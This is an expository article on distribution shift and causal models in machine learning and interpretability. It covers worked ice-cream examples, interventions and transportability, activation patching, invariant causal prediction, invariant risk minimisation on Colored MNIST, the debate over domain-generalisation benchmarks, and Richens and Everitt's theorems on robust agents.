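# Out-of-distribution generalisation and causal structure in the interpretation of AI models

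## Distribution shift and causal models

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to behave correctly on inputs that come from a different process than its training data did. Most training and testing assumes that every example, during training and afterwards, is drawn independently from one fixed process (abbreviated "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). When this assumption holds, a good score on held-out test examples is a fair guide to how the model will perform in use. A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the model's training data and the process that produces its later inputs. Inputs from the original process are called in-distribution, while those from a changed process are called out-of-distribution (OOD) or, in some papers, "out-of-domain".

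Distribution shifts are common. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) mention cameras that blur or compress an image, changes of viewpoint, and a detector of diabetic eye disease whose accuracy depended on socio-economic conditions in the Thai clinics that used it. Image classifiers can also miss a familiar object when it appears in a setting where the training photographs seldom showed it.

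Distribution shift matters for interpretability, the study of what a trained model computes on the way to its answer. Two models can give the same answers on every test example but compute them differently, and the difference may show in their answers only when the inputs change. Researchers can use causal models to describe both what changed in the process that generated the data and what inside the model responded to the change.

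### A correlation that fails and a mechanism that holds

Suppose sunshine leads people to wear shorts and to buy ice cream, but wearing shorts has no effect on buying ice cream. Let Z = 1 for a sunny day, X = 1 for a person in shorts and Y = 1 for a purchase. Half the days are sunny. On sunny days, 90% of people wear shorts and 80% buy ice cream. On other days, 10% wear shorts and 20% buy ice cream. Given the weather, the two choices are independent.

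Now train a model to predict purchases from clothing alone. Nine in ten of the people in shorts are out on a sunny day, because 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and so

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The same calculation gives 0.26 for people in long trousers. Shorts are a good predictor, and a model that outputs 0.74 and 0.26 is correct for this town.

In a second town, people have the same habits but the sun shines on one day in ten. Only half of the people in shorts there are out on a sunny day, since 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1 are both 0.09. Their purchase rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, but the model still outputs 0.74 for them.

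If everyone in the first town had to wear shorts, with the original mix of days unchanged, the buying rate among people in shorts would also be 0.5, because it would be the rate for the whole population. The match with the cloudy town is a coincidence. Shorts are still informative in the cloudy town, because people in long trousers there buy at a rate of 0.21, whereas clothing carries no information about anyone when everybody has to wear shorts.

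| Situation | Purchase rate, people in shorts | Purchase rate, sunny days | Purchase rate, other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun on half the days | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sun on a tenth of the days | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sun on half the days, everyone made to wear shorts | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The values in the last two columns are the same in all three situations. A model that predicted from the weather would have been right every time, because the weather determines the purchases. The rule by which a variable's direct causes set its value is called a mechanism, and a relation that stays the same across the environments under consideration is called invariant. Shorts are a spurious feature, meaning that they predict the answer in training without causing it and can stop predicting it after a shift. Schölkopf and colleagues give the real example of storks, whose frequency predicts human birth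 rates in Europe reasonably well, although a change in the stork population would not change the birth rate.

More data from the first town would not help, because 0.74 is the correct figure there. Some researchers argue on similar grounds that scale alone will not fix this kind of confusion.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The town's graph is X ← Z → Y. A causal model adds to the graph a rule for each variable. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, write such rules as equations, and in their notation the town becomes

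z = f_Z(u_Z), x = f_X(z, u_X), y = f_Y(z, u_Y),

where each u stands for factors outside the model. What an equation leaves out matters as much as what it contains. The absence of x from the third equation is a factual claim that a change of clothes, with the weather and u_Y held fixed, leaves purchases alone. The equations also carry an assumption on which everything else depends: each one stays as it is unless something intervenes on it directly.

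An intervention sets a variable, or changes the rule that sets it, from outside the system. To represent do(X = 1), delete the equation for x, write x = 1 in its place and keep the rest. In terms of probabilities, the graph lets the joint distribution split into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes, or parents:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ).

The distribution after an intervention then follows from what Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give as the truncated factorisation. Drop the factors of the variables that the intervention sets, keep all the others, and assign probability zero to any outcome that contradicts the setting. For the town, P(z) P(x | z) P(y | z) loses its middle factor, and

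P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = Σ_z P(z) P(Y=1 | z) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

So 0.74 applies when we observe people wearing shorts, and 0.5 when we make them wear shorts. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point with open umbrellas, which are a sign of rain even though closing them does not stop it.

A soft intervention replaces one factor with another without fixing the variable to a value. The move to the cloudy town is an example, since it changes P(z) and leaves the other two factors intact. Schölkopf and colleagues also count unplanned changes as interventions, such as when tastes drift or when engineers collect training data under tidier conditions than those of deployment.

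Richens and Everitt name two kinds of shift that cannot be described as changes to the mechanisms in the existing graph, namely selection of the sample and a change in the set of variables. Suppose a surveyor in the first town keeps only the records of people who wore shorts, bought ice cream, or did both. Everyone in long trousers who remains in the file bought ice cream, so their purchase rate is 1, compared with 0.74 for people in shorts, and wearing shorts now seems to make people less likely to buy. The relation between weather and purchases also changes, with 82% of people in the file buying on sunny days and 71% on other days. But the mechanisms in the town have not changed. To represent the selection, the graph needs an extra node, "in the file", with arrows from X and Y, and every probability must be conditional on that node being 1. A new variable more obviously requires a larger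 graph. If a frozen-yoghurt shop opens across the road, no change to the mechanisms for X, Y and Z can represent how many people go there.

Richens and Everitt point out that mixtures of interventions can reproduce any distribution over a fixed set of variables. Describing a shift as an intervention therefore conveys little unless we also assume that only a few mechanisms changed. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) states this assumption, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, as the claim that shifts come from changes in only a subset of a causal model's mechanisms. In the cloudy town, one factor of three changed, so two-thirds of what a causal model had learned elsewhere still held. Whether real shifts change so few mechanisms is an empirical question.

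Observations also usually don't settle which graph is right. Suppose nobody records the weather. A graph in which shorts cause ice cream purchases, with a purchase rate of 0.74 for people in shorts and 0.26 for everyone else, then fits the town's records of clothing and sales perfectly. It predicts a rate of 0.74 when everyone must wear shorts, but the true rate is 0.5. In a taxonomy of models, Schölkopf and colleagues list statistical models as able to learn from data but unable to predict under interventions. They list causal models as able to predict under interventions, with a question mark for whether they can learn from data.

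### Carrying a causal finding to a new population

Pearl and Bareinboim define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects learned in an experiment to a new population where only observation is possible. They use a selection diagram, which is a causal graph with extra markers on the variables whose mechanisms may differ between the two populations. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines a causal relation as transportable if the experimental and observational findings from the first population, together with observations from the second, uniquely determine its value in every model that fits the diagram.

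Suppose an ice cream van visits the first town on randomly chosen days, and its visits raise the purchase rate from 0.8 to 0.9 when the sun shines and from 0.2 to 0.6 when it does not. Averaged over the town's weather, the van raises purchases from 0.5 to 0.75. A gain of 25 points is the wrong forecast for the cloudy town. The effects within each kind of weather do carry over, and they need new weights:

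P*(Y=1 | do(van)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | do(van), z) P*(z) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63,

where the star marks the new population. Without the van the rate there is 0.26, so the gain is 37 points.

The right correction depends on what differs between the populations, and the raw data may not show this. Suppose fewer people wear shorts in a third town than in the first. If the reason is the weather, the van's effect needs reweighting as above. If the weather is the same and people there just dislike shorts, the original 25 points carry over unchanged, and reweighting by clothing would introduce an error. If people there respond differently to vans, reweighting can't correct the forecast, and someone has to run the experiment again there.

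Findings about the inside of a neural network raise the same problem. A researcher edits a model, measures the effect on one set of prompts, and wants to claim that it holds for others. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) regard failed edits as the predictable result of unexamined transportability assumptions.

### The causal structure of the network

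The causal structure discussed so far has been in the world, among things like weather, clothes and purchases. A trained network also has a causal structure. It takes in numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes the results from layer to layer to produce an output. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Each is computed from earlier numbers by a definite rule, so the network satisfies the definition of a causal model without idealisation.

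An AI model is also far easier to experiment on than a town. A tutorial by the Stanford AI Lab describes deep learning models as closed, deterministic systems in which the causal relations between all components are known. A researcher can overwrite one activation, leave every other rule in place and rerun the same input, whereas nobody can repeat an afternoon in a town with only the sunshine changed. The researcher still lacks a description at a useful scale. The complete list of multiplications explains every output but doesn't show whether the model is safe to deploy.

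The literature often conflates these two structures, but the model that predicts from clothing shows why they must be kept separate. Changing its input from trousers to shorts raises its output from 0.26 to 0.74. The shorts input causes the higher prediction inside the network, but wearing shorts does not cause purchases in the town. An experiment on the network could establish the first claim without being evidence against the second. A distribution shift changes the process that generates the inputs but not the network's weights, so the network applies the same rules to the new inputs.

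The two structures can correspond, though. Richens and Everitt, whose main result is that robust adaptation requires a causal model of the environment, cite work on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read a representation of the board from the model's activations, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is good evidence that the network used an internal variable that represented something in its world, but weaker evidence about how much of the game's structure it had captured, because the researchers edited only the board state.

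### Tools for looking inside

Most language models today are transformers, networks that compute a set of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. An attention head is a transformer component that moves information between tokens. For each token, the head computes a weight for every token available to it and adds in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

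A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. An ablation tests whether it does. The researcher removes or neutralises part of the network, for instance by setting its activations to zero, and observes the effect on the output.

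An interchange intervention, or activation patching, replaces an activation from one input with the activation that the network computed on another. The Stanford AI Lab explains it with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and stores their sum at an internal location, L3, before adding the third. On the input [1, 3, 5] the network outputs 9, and L3 should hold 4. On [4, 5, 6] it outputs 15, and L3 should hold 9. The intervention runs the network on the first input again, but replaces the activation at L3 with the one from the second. If the hypothesis is right, the output will be 9 + 5 = 14. An output of 9 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 15 would suggest that L3 also carries the third number. A single output of 14 is evidence for the hypothesis, and agreement on all pairs of inputs would establish that L3 plays the role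 of the partial sum.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the hypothesis agree. The tutorial reports that a model can score perfectly on ordinary test questions but imperfectly on this measure. This matters for generalisation because such a model gets the right answers without the hypothesised mechanism, and its test score doesn't show where its answers will differ from those the mechanism would give.

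A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, usually based on evidence from ablation and patching. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to reconstruct activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, and many different feature sets can do about equally well on both.

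Joshi and colleagues sort these methods by the causal evidence each provides. If a probe can predict from activations whether a model will refuse a harmful request, that is evidence of an association. If overwriting the activations changes the refusal rate, that is evidence that the intervention has an effect under the conditions of the test. Neither result shows that the researcher has found the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will survive a distribution shift such as a new style of attack. The group annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This judgement depends on how they read verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it is partly a finding about how the field writes.

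Researchers have used these tools to study what a trained network's behaviour on shifted inputs reveals about its mechanisms, and whether knowledge of its mechanisms can predict that behaviour. For example, someone who could see only the clothing model's outputs might test it in the cloudy town, find that it still gave 0.74 for everyone in shorts on the greyest days, and infer that it was responding to clothes rather than weather. Someone who could examine the model's internals might find that its output depended only on the shorts input, and could then predict the same error without testing it in the cloudy town.

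## Predicting from causes in the Colored MNIST experiment and after

In the ice cream example, a model that predicted purchases from the weather stayed accurate in both towns, and a model that predicted them from clothing did not. Many machine-learning researchers have concluded from cases like this that a predictor that uses only the direct causes of its target should keep working after a distribution shift. This is a theorem under certain conditions, and a 2019 experiment with coloured digits made the idea famous. But in the main benchmark comparisons on real data, models that use all the available information have done at least as well.

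### Using stability to find causes

Predicting from causes requires knowing what they are. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed using stability to find them. If predictions from causes are stable across environments, a researcher with data from several environments can look for stable predictions and see which variables they share.

Their method, invariant causal prediction, assumes that some set of predictors S* satisfies

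Y = μ + γ·X_S* + ε

in every environment, with the same coefficients γ and the same distribution for the noise ε, which must be independent of the predictors in S*. The predictors themselves may vary in any way. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of Y form such a set in a linear causal model, as long as the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y. The researcher doesn't have to know which variables the interventions changed. This is useful when the "environments" are just different hospitals or different years.

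The researcher fits a regression for every subset of the available predictors, checks whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors agree across environments, and discards the subsets where they clearly differ. The method returns the variables that appear in every remaining subset. The example of the two towns illustrates this, using purchase rates instead of regression coefficients because a purchase is a yes-or-no outcome.

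| Predictors used | Sun on half the days | Sun on a tenth of the days | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.26 | No |
| Clothing | 0.74 in shorts, 0.26 in trousers | 0.50 in shorts, 0.21 in trousers | No |
| Weather | 0.8 if sunny, 0.2 if not | 0.8 if sunny, 0.2 if not | Yes |
| Weather and clothing | 0.8 if sunny, 0.2 if not, in any clothes | 0.8 if sunny, 0.2 if not, in any clothes | Yes |

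Two subsets survive. Weather is in both and clothing in only one, so the method returns weather.

The guarantee follows almost immediately from taking the overlap. If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset with probability at most α, then the true set of causes survives with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it survives, the overlap can contain only true causes. So

P(returned variables ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

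This limits false inclusions but not omissions. With data from the first town alone, all four subsets pass, including the empty one, so the method returns nothing. It also returns nothing if the second town has the same weather but different taste in clothes, because the overall purchase rate is then 0.5 in both towns and the empty subset passes again. The method can learn about the target's causes only if the environments differ in ways that affect the target.

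*Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) extends the method to outcomes such as survival times and applies it to hospital records, with the number of a patient's other illnesses as the environment. The model with all the predictors was not stable. Every subset of predictors that the method did not reject contained age and cancer, so it returned those two as plausible direct causes of time to death.

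Each added variable doubles the number of subsets to search, so twenty variables give more than a million. The search cannot work on images, because a photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixels and no single pixel causes people to call the picture a cow.

### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses cows as its motivating example. If most training photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, a network can score well by classifying the landscape, and it will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Ordinary training, which the field calls empirical risk minimisation, pools all the data and minimises the average error. If the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other, the difference suggests that the background is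 not part of what makes an animal a cow, but pooling the data discards that information.

Invariant risk minimisation keeps the environments apart. It looks for a representation Φ, meaning a set of features that the network computes from its input, for which one and the same final classifier w is the best choice in every training environment. Writing R_k for the average error in environment k, the objective is

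minimise Σ_k R_k(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w being a minimiser of R_k(w′ ∘ Φ) over all w′, for every k.

The sum rewards accuracy, and the constraint excludes features whose relation to the answer varies between environments, because the best classifier using those features would vary too.

This is hard to solve directly, since checking each constraint means solving another training problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used an approximation. They let Φ be the whole predictor, fixed the final classifier at the number 1, and minimised

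Σ_k [ R_k(Φ) + λ · (dR_k(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative shows whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the error in environment k. If it would, the outputs are badly scaled for that environment and the model receives a penalty. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

A small example, simplified from one in their paper, shows the penalty at work. Let X1 cause Y, and let Y cause X2:

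Y = X1 + e, X2 = Y + h,

where e and h are independent noise with mean zero. When both have variance 1, the best linear predictor from the two inputs is ½X1 + ½X2. Now add an environment in which e has variance v. For this predictor the derivative there is (1 − v)/2, so the squared term is zero when v = 1 but rises to 1 when v = 3. For the predictor that uses X1 alone, the derivative is zero at every v. A large enough λ therefore drives the model towards X1. Invariant causal prediction would have trouble with the same two environments, because it requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution everywhere, and here even the correct subset fails that requirement.

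Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a linear predictor invariant across enough sufficiently varied training environments is invariant across all environments their definition allows. The number of environments required grows with the size of the representation. They had no comparable proof for nonlinear networks, but they reported that two environments were often enough in practice.

### Coloured digits

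Their best-known evidence is Colored MNIST, made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each image according to its final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but reversed the colour for 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

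The colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment, while the shape of the digit agrees with the label in 75% of images in all three. The causal order is the same as in the small linear example, with shape influencing the label and the label influencing the colour.

A classifier that simply follows colour would score 85% on average in training and 10% at test. Adding shape to it would gain nothing in training, because colour is the better bet whenever the two disagree. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks ten times with each method and reported these average accuracies:

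| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The ordinary network's training score is slightly above the 85% achievable from colour alone, presumably because it memorised some individual images. The new method scored almost 17 points lower than the ordinary network in training but almost 50 points higher at test. Its test score was still 8 points below that of the best invariant predictor.

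The reversed colours also show what the network had learned. A network that ignored colour could not have fallen to 17%, far below guessing. In the data the label determines the colour, but in the ordinary network the colour of the input largely determines the predicted label. The test revealed this without anyone examining the network's internals. Arjovsky and colleagues did examine one internal quantity, the single number that determines the network's prediction, and plotted how often the true label was 1 at each of its values, separately for each environment. The curves were closer together for the network trained with the penalty than for the ordinary one, though they still separated at extreme values, where there were few examples.

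The flipped labels and the extreme test environment both favour the invariant predictor. Without the flipped labels, shape alone would predict the label perfectly, and ordinary training would be much less likely to rely on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues note that ordinary training makes sense when a predictor with zero error exists. If the colours at test had agreed with the labels 80% of the time, the classifier that follows colour would have scored 80% and the best classifier using only shape 75%. Ignoring colour improves test accuracy only when the agreement falls below 75%.

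### How large a shift has to be

The linear example makes the trade-off exact. With e and h of variance 1, a predictor that uses X1 alone makes the error Y − X1 = e, so its mean squared error is 1. Nothing that happens to X2 can change this. The predictor that uses both inputs makes the error

Y − ½X1 − ½X2 = ½(e − h),

which has a mean squared error of 0.5. So in training, and on any later data from the same process, the effect X2 is worth having, as it halves the error.

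Suppose X2 shifts by a constant s, for example because a thermometer starts to read s degrees too high, so that X2 = Y + h + s. The error becomes ½(e − h − s), and its mean square is 0.5 + s²/4.

| Displacement s | Error using X1 alone | Error using X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.41 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.50 |

The two errors are equal when s² = 2, so the causal predictor has the lower error only when the displacement s exceeds about 1.41 standard deviations of the noise in X2. At s = 1, a researcher who chose the model with the lower error on the shifted data would still choose the one that uses the effect.

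The kind of shift matters as well as its size. Displacing the values of X2 leaves most of their information about Y intact, but forcing X2 to a fixed value a removes that information. If X1 has mean zero, the predictor with both inputs then has an error of 1 + Var(X1)/4 + a²/4, which is above 1 for every a.

The general result behind the example is a minimax theorem: the causal predictor minimises the maximum error. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state it as

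θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))],

where ℓ is the loss and Q ranges over every distribution that someone could produce by forcing the features to arbitrary values. For the theorem to say anything about a new domain, all the direct causes of Y must be among the features, the new domain must arise from interventions on the features, and the mechanism of Y must stay fixed. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a similar result in which the variance of the noise in Y may also change within a finite range.

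The linear example shows why the theorem holds. If a predictor puts any weight on X2, its error grows without limit as s grows, so only a weight of zero keeps the worst case finite. But this argument depends on s being unbounded. If we know that X2 will never move by more than 2, the predictor with the best worst case is 5/6 X1 + 1/6 X2, whose error is at most 0.83. So when the shift is bounded, even a very cautious forecaster in this example should give the effect some weight.

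It is just as important that the mechanism of Y stays the same. Suppose the rule for Y changes to Y = X1 + e + t, while X2 still follows Y as before. The causal predictor's error rises to 1 + t², but the error of the predictor that uses both inputs rises only to 0.5 + t²/4. X2 helps because it is an effect of Y and so shifts with it, while X1 does not. When the mechanism of Y changes, using only the causes can therefore give a larger error at every size of shift.

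### The benchmarks

By 2020 the invariance methods had competitors and critics. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), by Rosenfeld and colleagues, identified what Nastl and Hardt call major failure cases of the method. Such failures had been possible from the start because the method had no guarantee for nonlinear networks. Several groups responded with modified versions.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for domain generalisation, which means training on some environments, or domains, and testing on one that the model has never seen. Lopez-Paz was also one of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation. Many algorithms existed, but their inventors had tested them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. The choice of settings is a serious problem because a researcher who tunes a setting such as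 the penalty weight λ on the test domain has used information that a real user would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that an algorithm without a rule for this choice is incomplete. They built a common testbed for image data, DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three such rules, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the best published results across the datasets.

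*Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and random seeds did not reproduce its published results, because they led to different settings. The networks in that study's comparison had also been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so even the "ordinary" method began with features learned outside the benchmark. Neither point strengthens the case for the causal methods, which had the same advantages and still showed no consistent gain.

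When an algorithm designed to use causal features performs poorly in a comparison, the idea may be wrong or the algorithm may have failed to find those features. Nastl and Hardt removed this uncertainty by choosing the causal features by hand. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural division into domains, and sorted the features using published research and expert advice. They classed a feature as causal if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. A wider "arguably causal" group also included features that plausibly influence the target or where the influence runs both ways. In five tasks they also identified anti-causal features, which are effects of the target.

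The causal features for predicting a diabetes diagnosis were sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity and diet were arguably causal, because they affect the risk of diabetes, but people also change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. The domains were racial groups.

For each task and each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, chose their settings using only data from the training domains, and measured accuracy in both the training domains and the new domain. The main results are based on about 42,000 trained models.

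Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in the new domain in all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with only the strictly causal features came last. The drop in accuracy between domains was also significantly smaller for the models with all features in seven tasks. The causal features had the smaller drop in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model mostly predicted the majority outcome for everyone, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

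The results for effects closely match the linear example. Models with only anti-causal features did no better than a constant answer in the training domains, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five.

Causal algorithms did not help either. Eight tasks had enough domains to run invariant risk minimisation and four related methods, and none of these methods improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction selected at least one feature as a cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt report results for it. This is unsurprising, because the method is designed to avoid false inclusions, but it gives a forecaster few features to use.

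Part of the gap arises because the causal models had little information to predict from. In the hospital mortality task, they used 5 of 7,491 features. In seven of the 16 tasks, they essentially predicted the majority answer, which suggests that the selected causes carried little information about the target, rather than that their relation to it was unstable. The arguably causal group is a fairer test because it contains more features (1,445 for hospital mortality and 36 of 54 for voting), but models using it did not beat those using the full set in any task.

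### Replies to the benchmarks

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theorem, but they dispute whether its conditions hold in data of this kind. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) agree that the conditions failed but draw a different conclusion.

They examined the earlier study's plots of how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains. In the three datasets they looked at, the relation changed most for many of the features labelled causal. It shifted strongly for place of birth and race in predicting income, and for age and two kinds of disability in predicting public health insurance. It barely changed for many of the non-causal features, so a model with all the features could draw on plenty of stable information that the causal model lacked.

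Machlanski and colleagues suggest that the "causes" may be unstable because the labels are wrong or because some causes were not measured. The theorem requires the features to include every direct cause of the target, and survey data rarely do. If an unrecorded variable influences both income and one of income's recorded causes, and differs between states, the relation between that recorded cause and income will also differ between states, even though no mechanism has changed.

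Nastl and Hardt partly anticipated wrong labels. They removed causal features one at a time, added features one at a time to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each task. Almost none of these variations beat the full set of features. The exceptions were all in a task about whether students answer questions correctly, where leaving out the skill that the question tests improved accuracy in the new domain. That skill is among the clearest causes in the study, and they could not explain the result. The random subsets are strong evidence for a task such as childhood lead exposure, which has seven features and so only 128 subsets. For a task with 54 features, 500 subsets are a tiny sample and could easily have missed a better one.

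A third explanation for unstable causes is that the mechanisms differ between settings. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved results in Tennessee but much less so in California, and note that social scientists generally don't expect causal relations to be universal. A defender of the theory can answer that some further variable, such as the supply of good teachers, must account for the difference, and that a model that included it would be stable. This may well be true, but it doesn't help someone who has to make predictions from a dataset that lacks that variable.

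To show that causal features can still come out ahead, Machlanski and colleagues ran a simulation with one causal feature x and several non-causal features r, in which

y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise,

with s = 1 in training. When s stayed at 1, the model with all features did better. When s became −1, the causal model did better. The demonstration is less decisive than it looks. If r is independent of x and averages zero, the model with all features has an error proportional to (s − 1)² from this source and the causal model an error proportional to s², so the causal model has the advantage only when s falls below one half. The non-causal relation has to lose more than half its strength. The equation is also an odd model of the dispute, because r appears in the rule that sets y. Read as a causal model, it makes r a cause of y, and a change in s is then a change in the mechanism of y, which the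 minimax theorem rules out.

Constructed cases provide a little more evidence for the causal side. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example in which a model with causal constraints had a higher error than an unconstrained one on data like its training data, but a lower error once the correlations among the features had changed, as the theory predicts. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the same pattern might appear in some real tasks, such as predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinic's record system. They also point to promising results by other researchers on photographs of wild animals.

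The argument has continued in medicine, where a wrong prediction after a shift can harm patients. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) argues that designers should build models around stable predictors because several parts of the data-generating process usually change at once. This is sound advice if designers can identify such predictors. But if the changes affect how a disease develops or how doctors diagnose it, the mechanism of the target has shifted, and a model restricted to causes loses its guarantee.

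Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a forecaster can know in advance. Machlanski and colleagues fault the earlier study for not checking that its causal features were stable before using them. But a forecaster with the data to run that check can select stable features directly, whether or not they are causes. Causal knowledge is most valuable when such data are missing and there is good reason to expect that the features will change a lot while the mechanism that produces the target stays the same.

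Both groups also accept that causal features give the best results only when the shift is strong. Machlanski and colleagues refer to work on a condition under which the spurious correlation reverses, as it does in Colored MNIST. In the linear example, the model that uses the effect has the lower error at any displacement below 1.41, so a good score on data shifted by less than that is not evidence that a model predicts from causes. To find out which features a network uses, a researcher needs a test in which the candidate features lead to different predictions.

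## A theorem that reads a causal model off an agent's responses to shifts

Reversing the colours in Colored MNIST showed whether colour drove one network's predictions. Richens and Everitt considered what an observer could learn from an agent's responses to every shift in a large family. They proved that if the agent chooses nearly optimally after each shift, its choices determine the causal model of its environment, or at least of the part that affects its performance.

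Richens and Everitt ask what robust behaviour requires, whereas the invariance methods start from causes and aim for robust predictions. Transportability theory had already answered a version of their question, but only for systems whose assumptions about the world all take the form of a causal graph. A neural network may have other ways to generalise, such as a built-in preference for smooth functions, so they assume nothing about how the agent arrives at its choices.

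They also compare their result with the "good regulator theorem" of 1970. Its proof shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial. People often cite the theorem for the much stronger claim that any good controller of a system must have a model of that system.

### Regret and local interventions

An agent, in this setting, makes a decision D on the basis of whatever it observes, and a utility U scores the outcome. An image classifier qualifies, with its label as the decision and its loss, with the sign reversed, as the utility. A policy is a rule that assigns decisions to observations. Its regret is the utility it gives up on average compared with the best policy in the same environment:

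δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | this policy].

If one bet wins 60% of the time and another 50%, an agent that takes the second has a regret of 0.1. After a shift, regret is calculated in the shifted environment, so an agent has low regret only if it does about as well as possible under the new conditions.

The shifts in the theorem are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention σ applies a fixed function f to the value of a variable, without looking at any other variable:

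P(v | pa; σ) = Σ P(v′ | pa), summed over all v′ with f(v′) = v.

A constant f gives the familiar do(V = v). With f(v) = v + k, the intervention can move an object in a picture or add an offset to a thermometer's reading. For a yes-or-no variable, f can swap the two values.

Richens and Everitt have a good reason to allow only local interventions. An instruction such as "make Y depend on X" is impossible to carry out in a world where Y causes X, because it would create a causal loop. A local intervention makes sense whatever the causal graph is, so an experimenter can specify one without first knowing the graph.

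A mixture σ* performs intervention σᵢ with probability pᵢ, which gives

P(v | σ*) = Σᵢ pᵢ P(v | σᵢ).

Adding random noise to a measurement is a mixture of many small offsets.

### The three theorems

The theorems assume that each variable in the environment takes finitely many values and that the list of variables includes every common cause of the others. The agent doesn't have to observe all these variables. They also assume that the agent's decision affects the utility directly but doesn't affect anything else the utility depends on. Richens and Everitt call such a task unmediated. The task must be "domain dependent", which means that no single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment. Otherwise an agent could do well under every shift without learning anything. Recovering the model requires knowing the list of variables and the utility function.

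Theorem 1 covers optimal agents. For almost all tasks that meet the assumptions, the optimal policies under each mixture of local interventions together determine the causal graph and the joint distribution over all the utility's ancestors, meaning its direct causes, their causes and so on.

"Almost all" here means that if someone drew a task's probabilities and payoffs from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. Exceptions still exist. For example, suppose X affects only how widely Y varies around its average, and the payoff depends on Y so that only the average matters. Then changing X never alters the best decision, so nobody could detect X's effect on Y by observing the decisions.

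Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption that the agent is optimal. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, its policies determine an approximate model in which each conditional probability is off by at most γ(δ). This bound is zero when δ = 0 and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may lack true ones whose effects are too weak to distinguish from error.

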